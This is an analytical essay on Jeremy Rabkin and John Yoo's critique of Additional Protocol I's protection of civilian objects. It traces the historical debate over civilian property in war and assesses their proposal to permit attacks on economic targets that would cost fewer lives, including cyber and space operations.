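# Jeremy Rabkin's critique of restrictive readings of the laws of war for new weapons

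## The rules on what may be attacked, and how the Red Cross reads them

Jeremy Rabkin is a law professor at George Mason University, and John Yoo is a law professor at Berkeley who worked in the US Justice Department under George W. Bush. In *Striking Power* (2017), they argue that robots, cyber weapons and space weapons let states coerce each other with less killing than in past wars. They want the law of war to permit attacks on civilian property and economic targets, but not on civilians, where such attacks would lead to fewer deaths.

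The rules they dispute are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and covers wars between states. Its most active interpreter is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war. In *The 1977 Protocols*, the ICRC calls the rules on fighting and on protecting civilians the treaty's "major breakthrough".

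### The text of Additional Protocol I

Article 48, titled "Basic rule", requires the warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to "direct their operations only against military objectives". Lawyers call this the principle of distinction. Rabkin disputes its protection of civilian objects. *Anglo-American Dissent From the European Law of War* (Rabkin, 2014) defends an older British and American view that humane warfare does not require immunity for civilian property, and notes that no earlier treaty contained such a sweeping rule.

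Article 52(2) sets two tests for a military objective, and an object has to pass both. It must contribute effectively to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use". Destroying, capturing or neutralizing it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The treaty defines a civilian object only as one that fails either test. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, explains in *Legitimate Military Objectives Under the Current Jus in Bello* that "definite" excludes speculative gains and "military" excludes purely political ones. On this view, pushing the enemy to soften its negotiating position is not a military advantage, even if an early settlement would save many lives.

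When attackers doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is helping the enemy's military action, article 52(3) requires them to presume that it is not. Article 52(1) forbids reprisals against civilian objects. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that one side commits to make the other stop its own violations. So a state whose civilian power plants come under attack may not bomb the enemy's civilian plants in reprisal, even to deter further attacks. Article 51 also forbids reprisals against civilians, and adds that one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards them.

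Proportionality is a separate rule that limits the side effects of attacks on lawful targets. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the attacker can expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects that is "excessive" in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" the attacker hopes to gain. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that an attack is judged by what the commander could reasonably know beforehand, so a bad outcome alone does not prove a violation. The treaty supplies no ratio or formula. France voted against the article at the drafting conference because it thought paragraph 5 was so complex that it would hamper defensive operations.

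The ICRC's interpretation is stricter than the treaty's text. In the ICRC's 1987 *Commentary on the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*, Pilloud, de Preux and colleagues hold that incidental losses and damage should never be extensive. The treaty's word is "excessive", a relative measure under which a large enough military gain could in principle outweigh a great many deaths, whereas a ban on extensive losses would apply however large the gain. Lawyers still disagree about whether the treaty's wording allows the ICRC's reading.

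### One power station, test by test

The ICRC's online casebook begins with weapons and tactics, which must themselves be lawful, and then moves to the target, the incidental harm and the precautions. If an attacker used ordinary guided bombs against a power station that supplies both a large city and a military air base, the weapon itself would raise no difficulty.

The station powers the base's radar and fuel pumps, so it makes an effective contribution to military action. Dinstein lists power plants "serving the military" among the objects that are military objectives by their nature. The attacker must still consider what military advantage destroying the station would bring now. If the squadron has left, or the base can run on its own generators for the rest of the campaign, there may be none, and a station that was a lawful target in March may no longer be one in June. Dinstein quotes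 two other scholars who doubt that objects often pass one test and fail the other in practice. If planners cannot establish that the station supplies the base, it is presumed to be civilian and may not be attacked.

Article 56 also protects dams and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear station loses that protection only if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

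If this station burns gas and passes both tests, the whole of it is a military objective, because the law has no intermediate class of "dual-use" objects. Some lawyers conclude that damage to it no longer counts as civilian harm. On that view, a fairly minor military use could allow an attacker to disregard the city's loss of electricity. But Laurent Gisel, a legal adviser at the ICRC, reports in *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities* (2018) that the ICRC shares the more common view that the attacker must weigh the loss of the civilian function. American doctrine is similar. Under a 2013 US targeting manual, commanders are to balance a civilian need such as electrical power against the military benefit.

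Gisel's report records a 2016 meeting in Quebec of around twenty experts from sixteen countries, who spoke for themselves and not for the ICRC. Most of them also counted the lost civilian use. One would have counted only deaths, injuries and damage to other objects. The disagreement narrows for a power station, because a blackout affects hospitals, waterworks and sewage plants, and the resulting deaths count on either view. Lawyers call such delayed consequences reverberating effects.

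The rule deliberately counts civilian harm more broadly than military advantage. The advantage must be "concrete and direct", while the harm need only be expected, and the drafting conference rejected attempts to count only losses in the immediate vicinity of the target. A planner who can foresee that patients will die when a hospital's generators run out of fuel must count those deaths, but may not count the hope that the blackout will weaken the public's will to fight as a military advantage. Most of the Quebec experts would also count the loss of a livelihood when a particular market stall is destroyed, but not the general damage that fighting does to trade.

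A commander deciding whether an attack on the power station would cause excessive harm gets little help from military manuals or case law. The manuals mostly offer examples that nobody would dispute. For instance, it is disproportionate to bomb a refugee camp because the refugees knit socks for soldiers, but not to bomb an ammunition dump while a farmer ploughs the next field. There is little case law, and the most useful precedent for shared infrastructure concerns the Old Bridge at Mostar, which Bosnian Croat forces destroyed in 1993. Trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found in 2013 that the bridge was a military objective because the Bosnian army needed it to supply its front line, but that destroying it was disproportionate because it cut residents off from food and medicine. In 2017 the appeal judges declined to convict, reasoning that the destruction of a military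 objective could not be wanton destruction without military necessity. They did not decide whether it had been disproportionate, and one judge dissented.

If the attack passes this weighing, article 57 still governs how to carry it out. The attacker must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts change. Where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least, such as a substation that feeds only the air base.

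If the station serves only the city and not the air base, it is a civilian object and not a lawful target, so there is no weighing of civilian harm against military advantage. The attacker may not strike it even at night, with the staff gone and every hospital on backup power, or if a week without electricity would make the enemy government agree to terms. Rabkin and Yoo disagree with the ICRC about this case.

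### Why protect objects at all

The humanitarian answer is that people depend on physical objects to survive. Electricity keeps water clean and hospitals open, and Gisel's report notes that in long wars, even losing livelihoods and fleeing from basic services can raise death rates. For the same reason, Article 54 of the Protocol forbids attacks on crops, livestock and drinking water installations meant to deny civilians their sustenance, "whatever the motive".

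This argument is strong for power grids but much weaker for a luxury hotel or a state-owned bank. It also proves less than the ICRC needs. People's dependence on objects is a reason to count the foreseeable indirect deaths from an attack, which proportionality already requires commanders to do, but it does not explain why an object should be off limits when its loss would kill nobody.

For that, the restrictive reading depends on a claim about what commanders can judge. Under the existing rule, they judge what an object is doing for the enemy's forces now. If the rule permitted any attack likely to save lives, they would have to predict how long the war would otherwise last, how the enemy's leaders would respond to the damage, and who would die in the meantime. They would make these predictions in secret, under pressure and with a stake in the answer. The Quebec experts noted research in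 which people with military expertise reacted in radically different ways to similar scenarios. According to the ICRC's Commentary, the interests of the civilian population should prevail when there is real doubt about proportionality.

Dinstein, writing for himself rather than for the ICRC, makes the same argument against the US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations. The handbook permits attacks on "war-sustaining" objects, economic assets that pay for a war without directly supplying the fighting. Its example is raw cotton, which Union forces destroyed in the American Civil War because cotton sales paid for almost all the Confederacy's arms. Dinstein finds the link between such sales and the fighting too remote. He argues that the same reasoning would cover the coffee or bananas on which some countries' exports depend, and that in a long war almost every civilian activity sustains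 the war effort.

The line is blurry, as Dinstein admits. He calls article 52(2) too abstract to give commanders a workable test, and would have added a list of examples. Proportionality also depends entirely on a forecast. But under the present rules, a commander's forecast can only rule out an attack on something that already qualifies as a target. Under a lives-saved rule, the forecast itself would make something a target, and a mistaken or dishonest forecast would expose civilian property to attack with no earlier test to catch the error.

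The remaining argument concerns reciprocity. Under the Protocol's preamble, its protections apply whatever causes the parties espouse, because nearly every government at war believes, or at least claims, that its cause is just. If the law let states black out cities to shorten a war, the aggressor could do so as much as the state resisting it. Gisel's report records a related worry that if the proportionality standard varied with the type of conflict, the reasons for going to war would influence the rules for fighting it.

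### Cyber operations and autonomous weapons

Article 36, the Protocol's only article on new weapons, obliges a state that develops or acquires a weapon to determine whether existing law would prohibit its use. It makes no exception for weapons expected to be less harmful than older ones.

Cyber operations are hard to fit under article 49, which defines attacks as "acts of violence", because code can shut down a power grid without physically damaging anything. *The Principle of Proportionality*, a March 2023 ICRC paper on cyber operations, treats disabling a civilian object as harm, with or without physical damage. The attacker must also count foreseeable effects on whatever the targeted system controls, and damage to the networks through which the operation travels. In assessing the military advantage to be weighed against this harm, the ICRC excludes advantages that are solely political,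 psychological, economic or financial.

These positions rule out the operation that best fits Rabkin and Yoo's case, a bloodless and reversible shutdown of a civilian system to put pressure on a government. The ICRC also has a practical reason for caution. Civilian and military networks are so interconnected that a cyber attack's effects may spread more widely than a bomb's. That is a reason to doubt any particular forecast of light damage, though it does not show that such forecasts are always wrong.

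The ICRC has asked for new law on autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without further human intervention. Since May 2021 it has urged states to ban those whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people. It would restrict the rest, including by allowing them to attack only objects that are military by nature. An autonomous drone could then attack a tank, but not a school that has become a lawful target only because troops have moved in.

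### The states outside the treaty

Additional Protocol I had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to the article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Russia and China are among them, and Britain ratified it in 1998. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in December 1977 but never ratified it. Israel, India and Turkey never signed it.

A treaty binds only its parties, but customary law binds all states because states generally follow its rules and accept them as law. The ICRC counts proportionality among those rules. Dinstein reports that the United States also accepts the Protocol's definition of a military objective as customary law, but replaces "military action" with "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability".

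## Was civilian property ever protected as a general rule?

The ICRC's 1987 Commentary describes distinction as an old custom that the drafters of the Protocol merely wrote down. If so, Rabkin and Yoo want states to give up a restraint that armies accepted long ago. But Rabkin argues in his 2014 article that British and American lawyers openly rejected immunity for civilian property well into the twentieth century, and that the drafters made new law in 1977. Chapters 3 and 4 of *Striking Power* continue the argument through the world wars and the drafting conference.

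### The treaties before 1977

The earliest treaty that the Commentary cites for the rule is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states agreed that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military forces. But the declaration banned explosive bullets, and the Commentary acknowledges that the purpose was to spare soldiers needless suffering.

The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907, which govern land war, have no counterpart to the Basic Rule. They forbid the bombardment of undefended towns, which implies, as Rabkin reads them, that an army could bombard defended ones. They require special care with churches, hospitals and monuments, which implies that ordinary houses did not require it. A separate 1907 convention on naval bombardment let a fleet, after a warning, destroy "workshops or plant" that enemy forces could use. It also let a fleet shell an undefended port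 whose authorities refused to hand over provisions. The convention therefore permitted some destruction of civilian property to coerce civil authorities, but the fleet could demand only what it needed for immediate use, and article 4 forbade shelling a town for refusing to pay money.

Article 23(g) of the Hague Regulations is harder for Rabkin to explain. It forbids armies to destroy or seize enemy property unless the necessities of war "imperatively" demand it. Rabkin suggests that the clause may bind only occupying armies, which can choose between seizing a thing and destroying it, and may not cover targets still in enemy hands. The drafting history in his footnote gives this reading limited support. In 1899 the drafting committee proposed to drop the clause because later articles already protected private property under occupation. A Belgian delegate persuaded the conference to restore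 it by arguing that it might apply while fighting continued, and the clause appears in the section on hostilities. Rabkin thinks the delegate had in mind a town that an army held but did not yet fully administer. The German delegate then remarked that the clause could not forbid the destruction of buildings when military operations required it, and nobody objected.

Article 23(g) protected property by default but let commanders override the protection when operations required it. The article is much looser than the Basic Rule because it does not define a lawful target, but it is still far from a general permission to destroy property. How much it allows depends largely on whether putting pressure on an enemy government counts as a necessity of war, which the text does not specify.

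Western lawyers came close to the modern rule in 1923, when experts meeting at The Hague drafted rules for air warfare. The rules would have banned bombing to destroy private property "not of a military character" and limited air attacks away from the front to military objectives. Britain, which had the largest air force, declined to ratify them, and the other governments gave up the project. Rabkin is right that no earlier treaty in force contained the Basic Rule, but Western governments had known of the idea for half a century before the Geneva conference.

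### Bluntschli against Westlake

The argument over principle began with war at sea. Johann Caspar Bluntschli, a Swiss-born professor at Heidelberg, is the only jurist the Commentary names in its account of the rule's origins. He held that war is a relation between states, not between individuals. The formula came from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who had used it to show that conquerors may not enslave the defeated. In 1801 Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of Napoleon's officials, applied it to trade. Bluntschli concluded that a navy had no more right to take a merchant's cargo on the high seas than an army had to loot the warehouse on the dock. By the early twentieth century, most continental writers agreed with him.

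John Westlake, who taught international law at Cambridge, replied that states fight to make the enemy state accept terms, not merely to defeat its army. Even on land, he wrote, private property was immune only as long as it did not interfere with operations useful for "putting pressure on the enemy". The same premise appears in American treatises. James Kent wrote in the 1820s that a war between two governments is a war between all the individuals of both nations, and Henry Wheaton held in 1836 that a state at war may in principle seize enemy property of every kind.

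Self-interest explains some of this. Britain had the largest navy and the continental powers had the large armies, as Rabkin acknowledges. The American record is also mixed. Benjamin Franklin negotiated a treaty with Prussia in 1785 that renounced privateering, the licensed raiding of enemy merchant ships. President McKinley proposed a general ban on capturing private property at sea in 1898, the same year the US Navy was seizing merchant ships around Cuba. American diplomats always kept an exception for blockades. In 1907, Brazil proposed extending the land rule against destroying or seizing private property to the sea. Thirteen delegations supported the proposal, and the United States and twelve others opposed it.

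The dispute shows that no single principle of civilian immunity governed all warfare. It is a weaker precedent for attacks on land, because the British and American writers defended capture at sea by contrasting it with war on land. Richard Henry Dana, who edited Wheaton's treatise after the Civil War, explained that cargo is mere merchandise, which its owners send to sea for profit and can insure. Property on land includes things noncombatants need to live, and Dana warned that allowing its capture would open an "unlimited range of places and objects" to soldiers. Wheaton also noted that practice on land had softened. The Protocol leaves the law of naval warfare largely unchanged, so the Basic Rule never covered most of what Westlake was defending.

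Westlake also rejected an argument much like the one Rabkin and Yoo now make. Carl Lueder, a German jurist, had claimed that real necessity, including the need to win quickly, could justify grave breaches of the law. Westlake answered that such a rule would favor the most aggressive states, because they are usually the best prepared. He gave "the devastation of a whole region as an act of terrorism" as an example of what Lueder's doctrine would allow.

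Rabkin claims, more boldly, that Bluntschli's doctrine made war crueler. If war belongs to states alone, a civilian who resists an invader is a criminal. Westlake and another English jurist, W. E. Hall, objected to the doctrine for that reason. In 1914 German troops in Belgium and France shot some 6,000 civilians in reprisal for sniping that probably never happened. The jurists' objection was a good one, but Rabkin's causal claim is doubtful. Field Marshal Moltke, the Prussian commander of 1870, wrote to Bluntschli in 1880 to reject humanitarian limits, and insisted on attacking the enemy's finances, railways, provisions and even prestige. That is closer to Westlake's idea of war than to Bluntschli's. Isabel Hull, a historian whom Rabkin cites, traces the German army's conduct to its military culture.

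### The Union's war on Southern property

For attacks on land, Rabkin's best evidence is the American Civil War. In 1863 the Union army issued the Lieber Code, the first official manual on the law of war, drafted by the professor Francis Lieber. Article 38 allowed soldiers to seize private property only out of military necessity, but necessity covered anything that benefited the army or the United States. Articles 20 and 21 treated every citizen of a hostile country as an enemy, subject to the hardships of war.

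In late 1864 General William T. Sherman marched from Atlanta to the sea and devastated farms and railways in a strip about fifty miles wide and three hundred miles long. He told his superior, Henry Halleck, that the Union was fighting "a hostile people" as well as hostile armies and had to make them feel the war. General Philip Sheridan wrecked the farms of the Shenandoah Valley, and later wrote that "reduction to poverty brings prayers for peace" more surely than killing does. Rabkin argues that both men seem to have cautioned their troops against attacking civilians themselves. Abraham Lincoln drew a similar line in a letter defending the Emancipation Proclamation, which freed slaves whom the law then counted as private property. He wrote that civilized belligerents do all they can to hurt the enemy except for a few barbarous or cruel things, such as massacring noncombatants.

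These acts were done openly. Sherman acknowledged what he was doing, and Halleck, who had written a treatise on international law, congratulated him. In the Prize Cases of 1863, the Supreme Court upheld the capture of ships under the Union blockade and treated destroying an enemy's resources as an ordinary right of war. The blockade cut Southern cotton exports to less than a tenth of their earlier level.

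But the Code does not separate property from persons as neatly as Rabkin and Yoo's proposal does. Under Article 22, armies should spare the unarmed citizen "in person, property, and honor" as far as the exigencies of war allow, so both have the same conditional protection. Article 17 permits starving the enemy, "armed or unarmed", to make it surrender sooner. It is also uncertain how far the precedent applies beyond a rebellion. Article 156 directs commanders to put the burden of the war on disloyal citizens, and to police them more strictly than enemy civilians in a regular war. Sherman wrote that the Civil War differed from European wars because the whole population was hostile.

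### The bombing of cities

By the Second World War, the argument had moved from ships and farms to cities. The Royal Air Force first aimed at military objectives at night. In the autumn of 1941, studies of aerial photographs showed that only 15 percent of its bombs fell within five miles of the target, and it switched to attacking whole urban areas. Britain's air minister told Parliament that the raids would "de-house" German workers, not kill them.

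The legal reaction after the war was mild. Prosecutors at Nuremberg charged no German commander with bombing cities. In 1952 Hersch Lauterpacht, the leading British international lawyer of the day, defended both the bombing and the food blockade. He argued that in a modern economy, work of direct military importance can no longer be sharply separated from other work. He also argued that only continental writers had treated the distinction between combatants and civilians as the law's most fundamental principle. But he still held that attacks could not aim simply at killing noncombatants. Rabkin adds that the UN Charter of 1945 provides for national air force contingents to enforce the Security Council's decisions and does not confine them to military objectives.

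The UN Charter is poor evidence on this question because it does not regulate how wars are fought. It does not even forbid killing prisoners. The Nuremberg prosecutors had an obvious reason to avoid a charge that would have invited comparison with the Allies' own bombing raids.

The bombers' records are more revealing, because Rabkin and Yoo themselves report that American crews logged almost any attack on a city as a strike on its railway marshaling yards. Crews who believed that the city was a lawful target would have had no need to do this. In its 1986 judgment on US support for the Nicaraguan Contras, the International Court of Justice reasoned that a state tends to confirm a rule when it breaks the rule but defends itself by invoking an exception. By that test, Rabkin gets support from Sherman's open avowal but not from the American flight records. The bombing is also an awkward precedent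 for an argument about sparing lives, because the raids killed huge numbers of civilians.

### The Geneva conference of 1974–77

In 1956 the ICRC proposed rules to limit bombing, but governments ignored them. The rules would have confined attacks to military objectives, but they protected houses and vehicles mainly because civilians were in them. Rabkin and Yoo think this approach was sounder. They blame the later change on the politics of the 1970s, when the United States was losing in Vietnam and newly independent states, often voting with the communist bloc, had a majority at international conferences. The Geneva conference lasted three years and drew 124 states, compared with 64 in 1949. The Palestine Liberation Organization and the African National Congress also took part.

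Rabkin and Yoo compare the final treaty with the ICRC's 1973 draft, which already contained the Basic Rule and separate protection for civilian objects. Delegates added the presumption that a normally civilian object is not serving the enemy, and they banned reprisals against civilian objects. They kept the draft's ban on using civilians as shields but added that a defender who breaks it does not release the attacker from its duties. They also left shielding off the list of grave breaches that states must punish.

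It also relaxed the conditions for irregular fighters. The draft gave guerrillas prisoner-of-war status only if they served under a responsible command, distinguished themselves from civilians and obeyed the law of war. The final text protects a fighter who carries arms openly during an engagement and while visible to the enemy before an attack. It also counts wars against colonial rule, alien occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts.

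The companion treaty on civil wars is the strongest sign that the majority voted in its own interests. Many of the new states faced rebels at home, and the conference cut the treaty from 47 articles to about 27 after Pakistan's delegate called it too complicated. The cuts removed the general protection for civilian objects and the rule on proportionality.

This account explains the provisions on guerrillas better than it explains the protection of property. The Basic Rule, which Rabkin disputes most, came from the ICRC's own draft. The wording on incidental damage was a compromise. Arab delegations wanted to forbid any attack that destroyed civilian objects, even if it hurt nobody and however large the military advantage. Western delegations secured the more flexible word "excessive" in return for accepting tighter protection of civilian objects. A hostile majority did not force the treaty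 on the West, either. Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain ratified it in the late 1980s, Canada and Germany soon afterwards, and France in 2002. Some added reservations, and Britain kept a right to respond in kind to unlawful attacks on its civilians.

US Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger and Secretary of State George Shultz advised against ratifying the Protocol, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In a message to the Senate published by the Reagan Library (1987), President Reagan called the Protocol "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". He objected to the article on wars of national liberation and refused to give "recognition and protection to terrorist groups". George Aldrich, who had led the US delegation at Geneva, replied in *Prospects for United States Ratification of Additional Protocol I* that the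 president's advisers had exaggerated the flaws and ignored statements of understanding that would have cured them. Reagan's objections about guerrillas do not amount to a claim that civilian property is a lawful target.

### Words, deeds and customary law

In 2005 the ICRC published a three-volume study which found that almost every rule in the Protocol had become customary law, and so binds even states that never joined. Rabkin and Yoo object that the study relies on what states say instead of what they do. Their best example is its use of a 1938 speech by Neville Chamberlain as evidence that Britain opposed bombing civilian objects. A few years after that speech, British bombers set fire to Hamburg. The study also cites speeches by Hafez al-Assad of Syria and Saddam Hussein of Iraq, and statements by Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International.

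They would prefer rules that develop from the practice of states that actually fight. In the nineteenth century, Hall described the law of war as a collection of somewhat arbitrary usages with no master principle. In their view, states should learn what cyber weapons and drones do before agreeing on limits, and should observe those limits only towards enemies who do the same. Earlier treaties also relied on reciprocity. The Hague Regulations applied only if every state in the war had joined, and victims of a violation could retaliate.

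The complaint about method is fair, but conduct also has to be interpreted. If conduct alone made law, Assad's destruction of Syrian cities would count as a precedent, and his hypocrisy would be irrelevant. Custom also depends on what states accept as law, and their statements are the usual evidence of that. Rabkin's own history relies heavily on treatises by Kent, Wheaton and Westlake, which are commentary rather than state conduct.

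The US government formally replied to the ICRC study in 2007. John Bellinger, the State Department's legal adviser, and William Haynes, the Pentagon's general counsel, objected that the study relied too much on statements and military manuals and gave too little weight to the states with the most experience of war. They tested four of its 161 rules, on relief workers, the natural environment, exploding bullets and jurisdiction over war crimes. They did not test the rules on civilian objects and military objectives, so the reply rejects the ICRC's method without disputing those rules.

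The United States has also accepted the Protocol's two-part definition of a military objective in treaties that it did ratify, the amended protocol on landmines and booby traps in 1999 and the protocol on incendiary weapons in 2009. Those treaties cover only particular weapons, but the definition applies to all attacks in the Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual. Under the manual, "military action" is broad enough to include war-sustaining objects. An American official who wants to bomb an oil terminal therefore argues that it is a military objective, while Rabkin and Yoo would allow the attack even if the official conceded that the terminal was civilian.

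## The proposal to attack property and economic targets when that costs fewer lives

In chapter 5 of their book, Rabkin and Yoo would have a state attack civilian infrastructure instead of a military facility if this "required less force and presented less chance of serious death and destruction". The infrastructure need not help the enemy's forces. They would target it because losing it would put pressure on the enemy government, and the attack would kill fewer people than a strike on a base.

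The authors would keep civilians immune from attack and call sparing their lives a moral duty. They would also keep the Hague Conventions' protection for places such as hospitals and churches, unless the enemy uses them for military purposes. In their conclusion, they ask armies to avoid "direct physical injury" to anyone except enemy combatants. The word "direct" matters because a blackout injures nobody directly but may kill a patient on a ventilator. That patient's protection therefore depends on how honestly planners count indirect deaths.

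### War as pressure on a government

The principle rests on the idea that states use force to change what another government does, and that defeating its army is only one way to do so. Rabkin and Yoo point out that no American war since 1945 has ended with a formal surrender ceremony. In the 1990s the United States bombed Iraq because Saddam Hussein was obstructing UN weapons inspectors. The bombing was meant to pressure him to stop by inflicting losses, since destroying Iraqi bases did not in itself get inspectors into any building.

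Rabkin also uses bargaining theory to support the proposal. Two governments in a dispute would both do better to settle on terms that reflect their relative strength than to reach similar terms after fighting a war. They often fail to settle because each can bluff about its weapons and resolve. A limited attack gives the other side evidence of both, and a state that can make many kinds of limited attack has more chances to stop before full-scale war.

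This theory fits the new weapons less well than Rabkin supposes. A signal of resolve is most credible when it requires a large sacrifice from the sender, and drones and cyber weapons are attractive because they require little. Shutting down a bank's computers proves that the attacker can do it, but reveals little about how much the attacker would sacrifice to win. Rabkin acknowledges that cyber weapons also tend to work only once, because engineers study the code and fix the vulnerability.

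### Drones, code and satellites

A drone can wait over a target for hours and then fire a small missile at one component. Rabkin and Yoo would use it to disable an airport's radar instead of destroying the airport, or to cut the power line to a tractor factory instead of destroying the factory. They also imagine a robotic vehicle that sits on a communications hub to prevent repairs.

Cyber weapons offer more control over how long the damage lasts. Against a state that sponsors terrorism, such as Iran, the authors suggest cutting the electricity for a few days or shutting down the mobile phone network. They concede that this would not stop the state from funding terrorists, but they intend it as a deterrent.

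In space, they would allow attacks even on purely civilian satellites, preferably by jamming or blinding them until the conflict ends. They exempt satellites that warn of nuclear launches, because a government that lost them might expect a first strike. But their estimate of casualties is inconsistent. In chapter 7, they accept that disabling GPS would paralyze systems such as air traffic control, but conclude that "no one dies". In chapter 6, they write that hacking air traffic control and causing thousands of deaths in crashes looks like wanton murder. The difference between these operations may be whether controllers have a working backup, which the attacker may not know.

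Autonomous weapons change the argument for attacking economic targets very little. Rabkin and John Yoo oppose a ban on these weapons, would hold commanders responsible for the weapons' foreseeable decisions, and prefer a machine to a soldier if it makes fewer mistakes. But attacking economic targets also requires someone to judge, before launch, how a government will react to losing a power station, for example. The ICRC's proposed limits on autonomous weapons would exclude such targets.

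### The commerce raider as a model

Jeremy Rabkin developed the cyber version of the proposal before the book, in 2012, with Ariel Rabkin, who later gave him technical advice on cyber weapons for the book. Their paper *To Confront Cyber Threats, We Must Rethink the Law of Armed Conflict* traces the immunity of civilian property on land to a bargain in which an invading army left civilians alone if they stayed out of the fighting. There was no such bargain at sea, where a raider stopped a merchant ship, checked its nationality, seized it with its cargo if it belonged to the enemy, and saw to the crew's safety. In their view, a hacker is more like the raider than the soldier, because he takes little personal risk, rarely encounters the enemy's civilians, and can do economic harm without threatening lives.

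However, the raider could see who was on board and take them off before sinking the ship, whereas someone who shuts down a payment network cannot tell which users need to buy insulin that afternoon. In this respect, cyber weapons resemble submarines and aircraft, which could not search the ships they attacked. Rabkin and Rabkin report that the old restraints broke down in the twentieth century partly for this reason.

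They would match each response to the provocation. In the mildest response, a state might break into a foreign government's network and leave a mocking message. A stronger response would be a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a website until it stops working. A serious provocation might justify disrupting banks or transport for hours or days. They reason that declined credit cards would not kill people.

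Some of these responses would be reprisals against civilian objects, which Additional Protocol I forbids. Rabkin and Rabkin answer that the United States never ratified the Protocol, and that Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia joined it with reservations claiming a right to respond in kind. These reservations support the case for retaliation but not the wider proposal. Britain's, for example, covers only measures to make an enemy stop its own serious violations, and only after a warning. It would not cover a state that struck first by shutting down civilian banks in a dispute over a border or weapons inspections.

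Rabkin and Rabkin advise against attacking military command networks, although existing law directs attackers towards military objectives. They warn that an officer who suddenly loses contact with headquarters may overreact. Senior commanders who are losing control of their forces may use their weapons while they still can, which is especially dangerous if those weapons are nuclear. Rabkin and Yoo repeat the warning and add that an attack on civilian infrastructure may reassure a regime that the attacker does not want to destroy it.

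This is a serious problem for the Protocol's rules, but mainly in limited conflicts. The book accepts that hitting military networks might be worth the risk on the brink of a large war. It also describes how Israel reportedly disabled Syria's air defenses in 2007 for just long enough to bomb a nuclear site, a raid that did not lead to a war.

### What would count in the weighing

Rabkin's *Proportionality in Perspective* (2015), published two years before the book, defended the proportionality rule against the ICRC's reading of it. He argued that Western governments had sponsored the rule at Geneva and thought it consistent with most Allied tactics in the world wars. He wanted the context of an operation to matter as much as the formula, so that different military challenges could justify different levels of civilian harm.

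Rabkin and Yoo would have commanders replace the formula with a test of whether an attack's harm significantly outweighs its benefit in bringing the war to an earlier and less destructive end. Economic loss would count for far less than death, so tactics that cause only economic loss would not need the very strong justification required for tactics that kill large numbers of civilians.

They would also count military losses against an attack, whereas the Protocol's rule weighs only harm to civilians and civilian objects. They discuss this change only briefly, but the proposal depends on it, because many of the people spared when an attacker hits a bank instead of a barracks are soldiers.

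Against the harm an attack causes, they would weigh its success in pressing enemy leaders to concede. They also treat deterrence as a legitimate aim. As an example, they suggest that the damage from Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon may explain why Hezbollah did not join in when Hamas fired rockets from Gaza in 2009. But this single case has several possible explanations, which shows how hard it would be for a commander to put a value on deterrence before an attack.

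Rabkin and Yoo also want a defender who uses human shields to share the blame for the shields' deaths, though they do not say how large that share should be. The attacker would still have to take precautions, as police do when they rescue hostages. Lawyers already disagree about how shields should affect the weighing of civilian harm against military advantage, and *A Chink in the Armor* identifies two prevailing views.

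### A barracks and a payment network

Suppose a state can shorten a war by the same amount either by bombing a barracks or by disabling the enemy's national payment network for three days. In this invented example, the bombing would kill 60 soldiers and 5 civilians who live next door. The shutdown would kill nobody directly, but some people would die because they could not pay for medicine, fuel or transport.

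Under Additional Protocol I, the barracks is a military objective. The deaths of the 60 soldiers do not count against the attack, and 5 civilian deaths are probably not excessive if the unit matters to the campaign, so the bombing is probably lawful. A payment network that serves only civilians is a civilian object. If disabling it is an "attack", it is unlawful even if nobody dies.

Bombing the barracks would kill 65 people, so under the book's principle the network is the better target if shutting it down would indirectly cause fewer than 65 deaths. The two options are equal at 65 deaths, and bombing the barracks is better if the shutdown would cause more.

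That figure also depends on how much a soldier's death should count compared with a civilian's, which the book does not settle, and on how much each operation would shorten the war. If the war kills 20 people a day, the reversal point is 5 + 60*w* − 20(*b* − *n*), where *w* is the weight of a soldier's death, and *b* and *n* are the days by which the bombing and the network shutdown would shorten the war.

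| Assumptions | Indirect deaths at which the options are equal |
|---|---|
| Soldiers count fully; equal effect on the war | 65 |
| Soldiers count half; equal effect | 35 |
| Only civilians count; equal effect | 5 |
| Soldiers count fully; the bombing ends the war three days sooner than the shutdown | 5 |
| Soldiers count fully; the shutdown ends the war three days sooner than the bombing | 125 |

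In a country of ten million people where 8 in every 1,000 die each year, about 660 die in any three days. An extra 65 deaths would raise that number by about 10 percent, and an extra 5 would raise it by less than 1 percent. A planner probably could not forecast deaths from a payment failure that precisely, or predict to within three days when an enemy government will give in.

The proposal on human shields would have the opposite effect. If the enemy had placed the 5 civilians beside the barracks as shields, and the attacker ignored their deaths entirely, the first reversal point would fall from 65 to 60. Blaming the defender for those deaths reduces the number counted against bombing, which weakens the case for attacking the payment network instead.

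### How much existing law might already allow

American doctrine could also permit shutting down the payment network, but on different grounds. If taxes and export earnings pass through the network to pay for the war, an American lawyer could call it a war-sustaining object and therefore a military objective. The attacker would weigh the civilian harm as usual, but would not have to show that the shutdown would kill fewer people than bombing the barracks. The doctrine is looser than the book's principle in that respect, though narrower in requiring a link to the war effort.

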